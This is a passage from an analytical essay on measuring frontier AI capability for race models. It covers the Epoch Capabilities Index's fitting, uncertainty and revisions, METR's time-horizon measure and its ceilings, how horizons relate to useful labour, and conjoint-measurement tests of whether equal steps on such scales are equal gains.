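With σ_b = 0.1, this is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

To get an ECI value, a model needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90%. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%. The rule excludes models tested only on benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for them, so a model that scored 95% on every benchmark would have no ECI value.

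The final step converts every draw to the familiar scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 · (C − C_S)/(C_G − C_S)

where C_S is the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that draw and C_G is the capability of GPT-5. These two models come out at exactly 130 and 150 every time, so they have no credible interval. Their uncertainty does not disappear, since every other model's position depends on the distance between them. Suppose that new results raise GPT-5's estimated capability enough to widen this distance by 5%, while all other capabilities stay the same. A model at 140 then drops by half a point, and a model at 170 drops by almost two. The further the leaders are above GPT-5, the more an error in the anchors affects them.

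For a race model, the gap between two rivals usually matters more than either one's level. The right way to find the gap's uncertainty is to subtract one rival's value from the other's within each draw. If half the draws put the rivals at 168 and 165 and the other half put them at 172 and 169, each level varies by 4 points and the two ranges overlap, but the gap is 3 points in every draw. A modeller with only the published intervals would miss this and treat the gap as much less certain than it is.

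### Why old values change

Epoch AI fits all models together, so new results for one can change the values of others. In the example, scores from more models on the hard test might lower its estimated slope from 0.5 to 0.4. If Q stays at 2, the test's difficulty then rises from 4 to 4.5 and R rises from 5 to 5.75, although R's own scores are the same. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes such shifts as slight, but they can accumulate. The table compares three OpenAI models' values from around the launch of the index with those Epoch AI gave in September 2026.

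| Model | ECI around launch | ECI in September 2026 | 90% interval in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.8 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | 140.7 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The September values predate the Bayesian fit. Part of the difference may also be that Epoch AI originally rated each reasoning setting of a model separately (the launch column shows the high settings), while the later list has one value per model. Between the two lists, the estimated gain from o1-mini to o3 rose from 7.4 points to 10.4, which is 40% more progress over the same seven months.

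Anyone fitting a race equation to the index should therefore take all the values from one edition and keep a copy. Mixing editions can produce a larger error than using an old one. The gap between o1 and o3 was 3.6 points around launch and 4.4 in September, but subtracting o1's launch value from o3's September value gives 6.4.

### How much ability one benchmark covers

Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but be useful over very different ranges of capability. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The last two rows of the table below extend Epoch AI's comparison to the level of the newest models.

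| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 87.7% | 99.43% |
| 174 | 90.8% | 99.75% |

The expected score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 80% over 2 ln 4/α ECI points, or about 2.8/α. This range is 35 points wide for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. If the leading models gain 14 points a year, they take two and a half years to cross it on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI.

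Stewart and two colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record ECI of 174 in November 2026. Between an ECI of 170 and 174, the expected ARC-AGI score rises by only 0.32 percentage points, or about one question on a test of 400. Between 145 and 149, it rises by 20 points. A 4-point ECI lead is therefore easy to measure on ARC-AGI in the lower range but practically undetectable near the record. WeirdML scores rise by 3 points between 170 and 174, which is easier to detect but still well within the noise of many benchmarks.

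A steep benchmark gives more information about ability than a shallow one, but only over a narrow range. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula for how informative a question is, α²p(1 − p), where α is the question's steepness and p is the chance of a correct answer. The ECI's noise assumption leads to the same formula for whole benchmarks, divided by a constant that depends on how noisy each one is. If WeirdML and the steeper ARC-AGI are equally noisy, ARC-AGI is about seven times as informative at ECI 145. The two are equally informative at about 163, and at 170 WeirdML is nearly three times as informative. An index therefore needs a steady supply of new benchmarks, ideally both steep ones to separate models of similar ability and shallow ones to link models that are far apart on the scale.

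### Where the scale is weakest

The newest and hardest benchmarks are the least certain part of the scale, because hardly any model does well on them. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 4% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.2. The equation puts the benchmark's difficulty at 166. If the model had scored 1%, solving three fewer tasks out of 100, the difficulty would be 173. The slope is also not yet known. If it were 0.1, a score of 4% would mean a difficulty of 182.

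Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of benchmarks on which no model has done well yet. The first model to do well on one would then be rated too highly, because it would get too much credit for its score. In the data from around the ECI's launch, no model scored more than 27% on FrontierMath, so the upper half of that benchmark's curve was an extrapolation.

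Old and new tests can also have few models in common. In the same data, only five models had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. All five scored between 82 and 92% on GSM8K and between 1 and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so a direct comparison of the two tests would rest on the flat parts of both curves, near the ceiling of one and the floor of the other. Other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty link the two indirectly. Estimated differences between models released years apart depend on several such links in a row, and errors in them accumulate.

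Coverage is uneven too. Epoch AI said in a discussion of its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritises testing leading models, which leaves more gaps for smaller ones. As a result, the leader's position in a race is often better known than a distant follower's.

Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark, but the fitted curve still rises to 100%. As a result, the fit can underestimate a strong model's ability or overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. When the errors affect all models alike, the fit can partly compensate by giving the benchmark a higher difficulty and a lower slope.

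Developers' choices affect some models' scores more than others'. Many scores come from companies' own reports, and a company can leave out the tests on which its model did badly. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which are published even when a model does badly. But these results can still be biased if a developer has trained a model to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the lead of closed models.

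Ho and colleagues looked for such an effect by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one major developer had reported a result and once from benchmarks on which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or roughly 3 ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of a similar size, so the gap could be due to chance. But the test was not sensitive enough to rule out a 3-point bias, which is close to the gap between leading models. According to Epoch AI's page *Alexander Barry*, only 4 points separated the top three models on the index when GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026.

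Race models face their hardest problem when the leaders outgrow the tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely one score determines a model's ECI. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's fourth tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. If two rivals both scored about 95% and their errors were independent, the gap between them would be uncertain by 5.7 points, which is larger than most gaps one would want to measure. The post warns against taking its exact curves seriously, but any S-shaped curve that flattens out near 100% makes high scores a less precise measure of ECI.

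A score of 100% implies infinite log-odds, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the difficulty, and 99% to 22 points above. The cut-off matters more under the Bayesian fit than under least squares, because the Bayesian fit assumes little noise near 100%. An error of one percentage point therefore counts about 25 times as heavily at an expected score of 99% as at 50%. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, two weeks after the new method came out.

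A developer can extend the scale by adding its own harder tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes how Anthropic combined internal and public benchmarks when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't repeat such a fit without the internal scores, and a rival that hasn't taken the internal tests can be measured only as well as the public ones allow. Harder public tests would be more useful for a race model with two sides.

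### Other ways to combine scores

The simplest alternative is to average each model's scores, but this works badly when models have taken different tests. In the example with the easy and the hard test, Q averages 57.5% and S, which took only the easy one, averages 73%, so S ranks above Q although Q is one unit more capable. Averaging avoids this problem if every model takes every test, but the average has the same ceiling as the tests and has to be restarted whenever someone adds one. Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier research in which item response theory ranked language models more reliably than average accuracy did.

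One dataset contains the answers of 65 models to each of 109,564 questions. A method built on it uses a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The method represents each model by several abilities instead of one. Because it works with individual questions, splitting a benchmark in two would not change any weights. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which include most of the leading competitors.

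In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues combined benchmark scores using principal component analysis, in work that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* discusses as a forerunner. The technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. A handful of these sums accounted for much of the variation, and within some families of models they rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. This was early evidence that one or a few numbers can summarise many benchmarks. But a weighted sum of percentages is still limited by the 100% ceiling on each score, and the standard technique needs a score for every model on every test.

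Elo ratings, the chess-style ratings that Arena uses, resemble the ECI more closely. They use the same logistic curve, with the opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Because new models compete with each other, the test gets harder as they improve, although easy questions can still hide their differences. However, Ho and colleagues note that such ratings require people to keep voting, while their own method reuses existing results and also estimates each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style results out of the ECI because the index's equation needs scores between 0 and 1.

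None of these numbers shows how an AI compares with a person. The OECD makes that comparison with nine indicators based on human psychology. Each has five levels, the highest representing full human equivalence, and the OECD places current systems between levels 2 and 3. The levels are easy to explain to a government, but they only rank systems. They are also too coarse for a race model, because two competitors on the same level would have a gap of zero until one of them moved up.

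A fit like Epoch AI's could also include people as test-takers, with their own capability values. This is difficult because human and AI strengths differ. Someone who solves nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but has to guess on graduate-level science questions would rank far above many models on the first test and far below them on the second. METR's time horizon accounts for human performance differently, using the time people take to complete tasks.

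## Measuring capability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon measures an AI model's capability in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Hours also appeal to race modellers because they have a true zero and a unit that doesn't depend on any AI model.

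### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps.

1. Time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, t is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours.
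2. Have the AI model attempt every task six times. A program grades the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. Fit the curve P(success) = σ(α(ln h − ln t)), where σ is the logistic curve and α describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.
4. Read off h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the curve gives 50%.

Suppose a model solves 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. The log-odds are 1.39 and −1.39, so the horizon lies halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(0.5 × 8) = 2 hours. From the shorter tasks to the longer ones, the log-odds fall by 2.77 and ln t rises by 2.77, so α = 1. The curve then simplifies to

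P(success) = h/(h + t)

and predicts a success rate of 2/(2 + 4), or 33%, on 4-hour tasks.

This is the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. But Epoch AI has to infer difficulties from scores, while METR can measure them by timing people on the tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success varies among these tasks and isn't 50% on every one. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

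Which AI model leads can depend on the choice of a 50% success rate, because METR's standard method gives each model its own α. If model A has a horizon of 4 hours and α = 0.5, and model B has 2 hours and α = 1, A is ahead at 50%. But A reaches 80% success only on 15-minute tasks, while B reaches it on half-hour ones. According to METR's (2026) note on the measure's limitations, doing better on very hard tasks can also lower a model's 80% horizon, because a single curve is fitted to both easy and hard tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that giving all models the same α predicts unseen results better on nearly every test. A shared α also ranks the models in the same order at every success rate, so it is the better choice for race models.

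### What an hour offers a race equation

The size of an ECI point changes when Epoch AI re-estimates its two reference models, but an hour stays the same. Hours also give "twice the level" a definite meaning, which the drag term ax in Richardson's equations requires. Because both rivals' horizons are measured in hours, a modeller can compare the coefficients k and l.

The number of hours a task takes depends on who does it. METR's contractors start each task with about as much context as a new employee, and people who already know the project would be faster. If everyone were twice as fast, all time horizons would halve, but this would only change the unit, so it wouldn't affect the stability of a race.

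An error in the human times is more serious if it varies with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under several assumptions about human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If the people timed on the 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on the 1-hour tasks, the long tasks would be rated too short, and horizons would seem to grow too slowly.

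Even perfectly measured times would not make capability a ratio quantity. Time has a ratio scale, but showing that capability is proportional to time takes a further argument. "Twice as heavy" has a meaning because two one-kilogram sacks balance a two-kilogram sack, but two AI agents with one-hour horizons generally can't do a two-hour task between them. METR recognises this in its definition of a task, which counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

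### Doubling times from 2025 to 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) presented the first results. On about 170 tasks, the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is a factor of 3.3 a year.

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the original tasks with a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. On the new set, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one. The yearly growth factor rose from 4.6 to 6.9, although the two calculations used mostly the same AI models. A race modeller would get an exponential growth rate about a quarter higher from the new set than from the old one. The seven-month doubling time goes back to 2019 and uses the old tasks, so comparing it with 131 days doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up.

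METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI research depends on are still growing fast but have become harder to measure. METR, which popularised measuring capability in hours, also includes its own capability index, the MCI, in the update.

METR also added some tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

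Models are improving at such tasks, but the improvement is hard to express in hours. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades are ordinal, so they give no rate of change. A modeller who uses the horizon as x is therefore modelling a race in tasks that a program can grade. Tasks of that kind may make up a large part of AI research, but OpenAI reported in November that its models also do worse on real tasks set by employees than on METR's original set.

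### The ceiling returns

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. METR (2026) reported that most of the tasks driving the original estimates took people 8 hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The best models caught up with these tasks within weeks.

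In the original set, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

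The upper end of that interval is 12.5 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is almost 16 months of progress. The error in the gap between two rivals is somewhat smaller, because both are tested on the same tasks, but METR advises against drawing conclusions from a difference of 10 or 20%.

A rough calculation shows why the intervals are so wide. Suppose the 31 longest tasks all take people 12 hours and α = 1. A model with a 12-hour horizon should solve half of them, and a model with a 24-hour horizon should solve two-thirds. Doubling the horizon adds only about five solved tasks, and the standard error from chance alone is almost three. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model passes a given task every time or fails it every time, so repeating the attempts helps little. Including shorter tasks also helps little, because doubling the horizon raises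 the expected success rate on a one-hour task only from 92% to 96%.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A race model that used the chart after that date would have had a precise-looking number for the leader based on almost no information.

Harder tasks can raise the ceiling, but timing people on them soon becomes impractical. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For 31 tasks that each take a working month (167 hours), this would require more than 20,000 hours of skilled labour, or about ten years of one person's work. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR already had to use an expert's estimate instead of a measured human time for 29% of the tasks, and Cotra notes that this is more common for long tasks.

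*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulties from the results of AI models and calibrates them to known human times, which is much cheaper than running new human studies. But beyond the longest task that anyone has timed, the hours are extrapolated from an index, so they are no longer an independent check on it.

### One record on two scales

The ECI and the time horizon mostly describe the same progress. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues took AI models that had both a METR horizon and a capability C on their own scale, from which the ECI developed. They fitted a line to about 60% of these models, tested it on the rest, and obtained

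horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with R² = 0.85, so C accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data had a median R² of 0.62. The table applies the formula to five OpenAI models.

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
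| o3 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute |

The formula is about right for GPT-4 and a third too high for GPT-5. From GPT-4 to o1, capability rises by 0.68 units and the horizon by 42 minutes. From o3 to GPT-5, capability rises by only 0.14 units but the horizon rises by 73 minutes, so which advance is larger depends on the scale.

The formula also applies to the trend. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved linearly, by 0.55 units a year. The formula converts this to growth by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, which means doubling about every four months. One doubling corresponds to 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points Epoch AI mentioned when it launched the index.

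Under the formula, Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI of 174 would correspond to a horizon of about 125 hours, or three working weeks. That is far beyond METR's tested range, and nobody has checked the formula at horizons anywhere near that long.

Nguyen and Fithian found an even closer match within METR's data. They estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Once shifted and rescaled, these estimates matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So ln h behaves like an ordinary ability score, and the exponential growth appears when METR converts it into hours.

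### When one release outweighs all earlier progress

Nguyen and Fithian cite Gregory Lewis among the critics of the time horizon. Lewis starts from METR's estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase from one version to the next was a larger gain than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

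Changing the unit or the zero point doesn't help, because the relative sizes of the two steps stay the same. On the 80% horizon, the latest step is only about 40% as large as all the growth before it, and the estimates for both models are uncertain. But any quantity that keeps doubling has the same problem, since each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined. On a logarithmic scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which seems more plausible.

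Plausibility is weak evidence, however. A savings account at a fixed rate of interest also gains more in its latest doubling than in its whole earlier history, and nobody concludes that the money isn't real. The objection needs a reason to think that hours exaggerate capability, and Lewis offers one. The time people need may itself grow exponentially with the difficulty of a task:

t = e^(D − A)

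where D is the difficulty and A is the person's ability. In psychological tests, people's response times do tend to follow this pattern. Their logarithms are roughly normally distributed, and a more able person is faster by a roughly constant factor.

A combination lock, for example, takes a person ten times as long to open by trial and error for each dial added. If a machine learns to handle one more dial each year, its horizon in hours of human work grows tenfold each year. This growth is exponential, even though the machine improves by a steady one dial a year, because the time a person needs rises exponentially with the number of dials.

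METR's data can't show whether h or ln h is the right measure of AI capability. The fitted curve depends on h and t only through ln h − ln t, so it predicts the same successes and failures whichever measure a modeller chooses. But steady growth in ln h is exponential growth in h, so in a race equation the same trend implies no feedback if capability is ln h and a runaway race if it is h. To choose between them, a modeller has to look at something that capability affects outside the test.

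### Hours as a measure of useful labour

The best argument for measuring capability in hours is economic. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and METR describes the horizon as the amount of uninterrupted human labour that an AI can replace with 50% success. If x in a race model stands for the work that AI contributes, it is no longer absurd for one release to outweigh all earlier ones. An assistant that can handle a day's work might save an engineer far more time than one that can handle only four-minute tasks.

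Davidson (2026) similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* that a recent moderate rise in the ECI led to a large increase in the quality-adjusted research labour that AI supplies. This gives some support for measuring labour in hours rather than index points.

METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often probably fails in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. With α = 1, a model with Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes reaches that rate only on tasks that take humans up to 15 minutes.

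Even without such failures, labour would not be proportional to the horizon. For example, a job's working time might be spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over tasks lasting from one minute to one working month, and an AI might do every task shorter than its horizon without using any human time. With a horizon of 293 minutes, the AI does 62% of the work, so output per human hour is 2.6 times what it was without the AI. With a horizon of 719 minutes, it does 71% and the factor is 3.5. The horizon has grown by a factor of 2.5, but output per human hour has grown by a factor of only 1.3. As the horizon approaches a month, however, output per human hour grows without limit, because the remaining human work approaches zero.

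Evidence from other kinds of work also weakens the link between hours and value. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not predict whether AI models succeeded at it, although price should roughly track the hours involved. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

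Productivity studies test this more directly. When horizons were around one hour, METR found that AI made experienced programmers about 20% less productive. When horizons were about five hours, it found a gain of around 20%, with many caveats. Output per programmer therefore rose by a factor of 1.5 while the horizon rose by a factor of 5, or roughly with the fourth root of the horizon.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The speed-up compares the human hours needed for the same result, so it measures useful labour without relying on the time horizon. But it comes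 from a pilot with a single task.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up AI development across a whole company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), with the speedup probably due mostly to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The doubling also refers partly to progress on the ECI, which presupposes that equal steps on that index are equal gains.

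At a doubling time of 131 days, horizons grow almost sevenfold in a year, so a doubling of research speed is again far less than proportional. Part of the reason may be that research also needs computing power, which longer horizons don't supply. Davidson still considers such bottlenecks plausible, though the recent speed-up rules out the strongest versions. A modeller who wants x to stand for AI labour should therefore use a power of the horizon, such as h^0.25 for the programmers, which fits the evidence better than the horizon itself. With that exponent, a fourfold lead in horizon would be a technology lead of only about 1.4 to 1 in Sytsma's model, where X multiplies the output of labour.

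## Checking whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains

A race equation fitted to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a rise from 140 to 150 as the same gain as a rise from 160 to 170. This matches Epoch AI's description of the index as linear, meaning that a ten-point rise is in theory equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

In the equation behind the ECI, equal steps on the scale multiply a model's expected odds on a given benchmark by equal factors. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 80% means odds of 4. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the expected odds by e^(10α), where α is the benchmark's slope. This factor is 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 8.2 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Each factor is the same from 140 to 150 as from 160 to 170. This follows from the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumed,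 so it is not a finding about AI models.

### Where the equal steps come from

The link function is the curve that converts ability into an expected score. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the link function creates the intervals of the ECI, much as the bell curve creates those of IQ. In a classical IQ test, psychologists rank people by how many questions they answer correctly, then spread the ranks along a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists chose that curve.

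The ECI uses scores, not just ranks, but the size of a step in ability still depends on the link function. Suppose four models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on the same benchmark. The table gives the steps in ability between them under four link functions, with the step from 50% to 73% set to 1.

| Link function | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
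| Normal curve (cumulative bell curve) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided curve, 1 − e^(−e^x) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Straight line | 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

All four rank the models in the same order. If the models were released a year apart, progress would be steady on the logistic curve but would slow by more than two-thirds on the straight line.

Real benchmark data barely distinguish these two cases. When Ho and colleagues tried both, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. The Akaike information criterion, another measure of fit, favoured the logistic curve by 18 points. That would be strong evidence if the errors were independent and normally distributed, but three of Ho and colleagues' four tests of the errors rejected a normal distribution. The choice of curve matters less in the full fit than in the table, because most models also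 have scores in the middle of some benchmark's range, where the curves nearly agree.

Data can settle such a question if there are enough extreme results. Chess ratings originally used the normal curve, and Lewis notes that they moved to the logistic curve because weaker players beat much stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. For a gap of 800 points, the logistic curve gives the weaker player an expected score of 1.0%, while the normal curve with Elo's original spread gives 0.23%. Thousands of games are enough to show which curve fits better, but AI benchmark results near 0 and 100% are too noisy for the same test.

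The choice of scale matters when comparing the steps between OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5, so the later step is larger on their scale, at 0.99 units against 0.61. They suggest that releases such as GPT-4o and o3 had already accustomed people to much of the improvement, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because so few scores exist. They also used text-davinci-001, a later version trained to follow instructions, as GPT-3, which probably makes the earlier step look smaller.

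Lewis's simpler explanation is that the intervals need not match anyone's sense of progress. Taking the natural logarithm of the three capabilities makes the steps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48, and keeps the models in the same order. If capability is instead measured as the time horizon in hours, Lewis estimates that the later step is about 30 times as large as the earlier one.

### Whether all benchmarks share one curve

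Lewis doesn't expect much to change if Epoch AI swaps the logistic curve for another curve and applies it to every benchmark. ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so charts of the two look similar. But ranks are a poor measure of how fast models improve. If Anthropic went from its current best model to a far stronger one in a single release, the top rank would rise by one, but if it reached the same model through a hundred small upgrades, the top rank would rise by a hundred.

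A more serious problem is that the fit gives every benchmark the same curve, apart from shifting it sideways and stretching it. There is good reason to doubt that the curves are this similar. Suppose a model solves every task whose difficulty is below its capability and fails all the others. Its score is then the share of tasks below that level, so the shape of the benchmark's curve depends only on how its makers spread the difficulties. Real models come fairly close to this on METR's tasks, where 83% of their results are consistent passes or failures.

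The curve is logistic only if the task difficulties form a particular bell shape around a single centre. This would have to be true of benchmarks of chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks alike. Benchmark makers choose tasks for many reasons, such as what experts could write or which software bugs were on record, and nothing ensures that the difficulties will have that shape.

On its website, Epoch AI plots each benchmark's scores against the ECI, together with the fitted curve, so readers can spot individual benchmarks whose scores follow a different curve. But the ECI values come from a fit that assumed logistic curves, so the plots can't reveal a distortion that most benchmarks share.

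If a benchmark's true curve is the lopsided one in the table, the logistic fit would space the four models evenly, although the last gain is only 56% as large as the first. If benchmarks deviate from the logistic curve in unrelated ways, these errors partly cancel out where benchmarks overlap. If harder benchmarks are consistently more lopsided than easier ones, the errors add up, and the index can show steady progress while capability is slowing down. The opposite pattern can hide an acceleration. Lewis suspects that changes in the benchmarks also contributed to the index's speed-up in 2024.

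School testing has the same problem. To follow children over several years, examiners link easy tests for young pupils to harder ones for older pupils. Lewis reports that the gaps between children grow or shrink over the school years depending on the linking method, with little evidence to show which method is right. Examiners may have hundreds of questions and thousands of answers to each, whereas the ECI uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

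### A test that uses only the order of scores

Additive conjoint measurement is a way to look for equal steps without assuming a particular curve. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced it in a 1964 paper. It applies when two things jointly determine a third, as a model's capability and a test's difficulty determine a score.

Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, use the example of momentum, which depends on mass and velocity. Suppose someone can tell only which of two moving balls has more momentum. If ball A at low speed has the same momentum as ball B at high speed, and B at the same low speed matches ball C at the same high speed, then A is heavier than B by the same factor as B is heavier than C. Comparing only the order of momenta has therefore given two equal steps on a logarithmic scale of mass.

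The same reasoning works for AI models. If model A scores as well on a hard test as model B does on an easy one, A's lead over B equals the difference in difficulty between the tests. If B also scores as well on the hard test as model C does on the easy one, B leads C by the same amount. This requires the same curve to relate score to capability minus difficulty on both tests, but we don't need to know the curve's shape.

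The scores have to meet two conditions, independence and double cancellation. Independence means the models rank in the same order on every test, and the tests rank in the same order for every model. Double cancellation is harder to see, and checking it requires three models and three tests. The scores in this invented example satisfy independence.

| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
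|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 35% | 20% |

A scores higher on the medium test (75%) than B does on the easy one (70%), so A's lead over B is larger than the step in difficulty from easy to medium. B scores higher on the hard test (40%) than C does on the medium one (35%), so B's lead over C is larger than the step from medium to hard. Together, these mean that A's lead over C is larger than the step from easy to hard, so A should score higher on the hard test than C does on the easy one. But A scores 50% on the hard test, and C scores 60% on the easy one. No set of capabilities and difficulties can produce these scores with one shared curve, whatever its shape.

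If both conditions hold, along with some technical ones about how finely capabilities and difficulties can be matched, we can assign numbers to capability and difficulty so that the score depends only on their difference. Luce and Tukey proved that these numbers form an interval scale.

### Why the ECI fails the test

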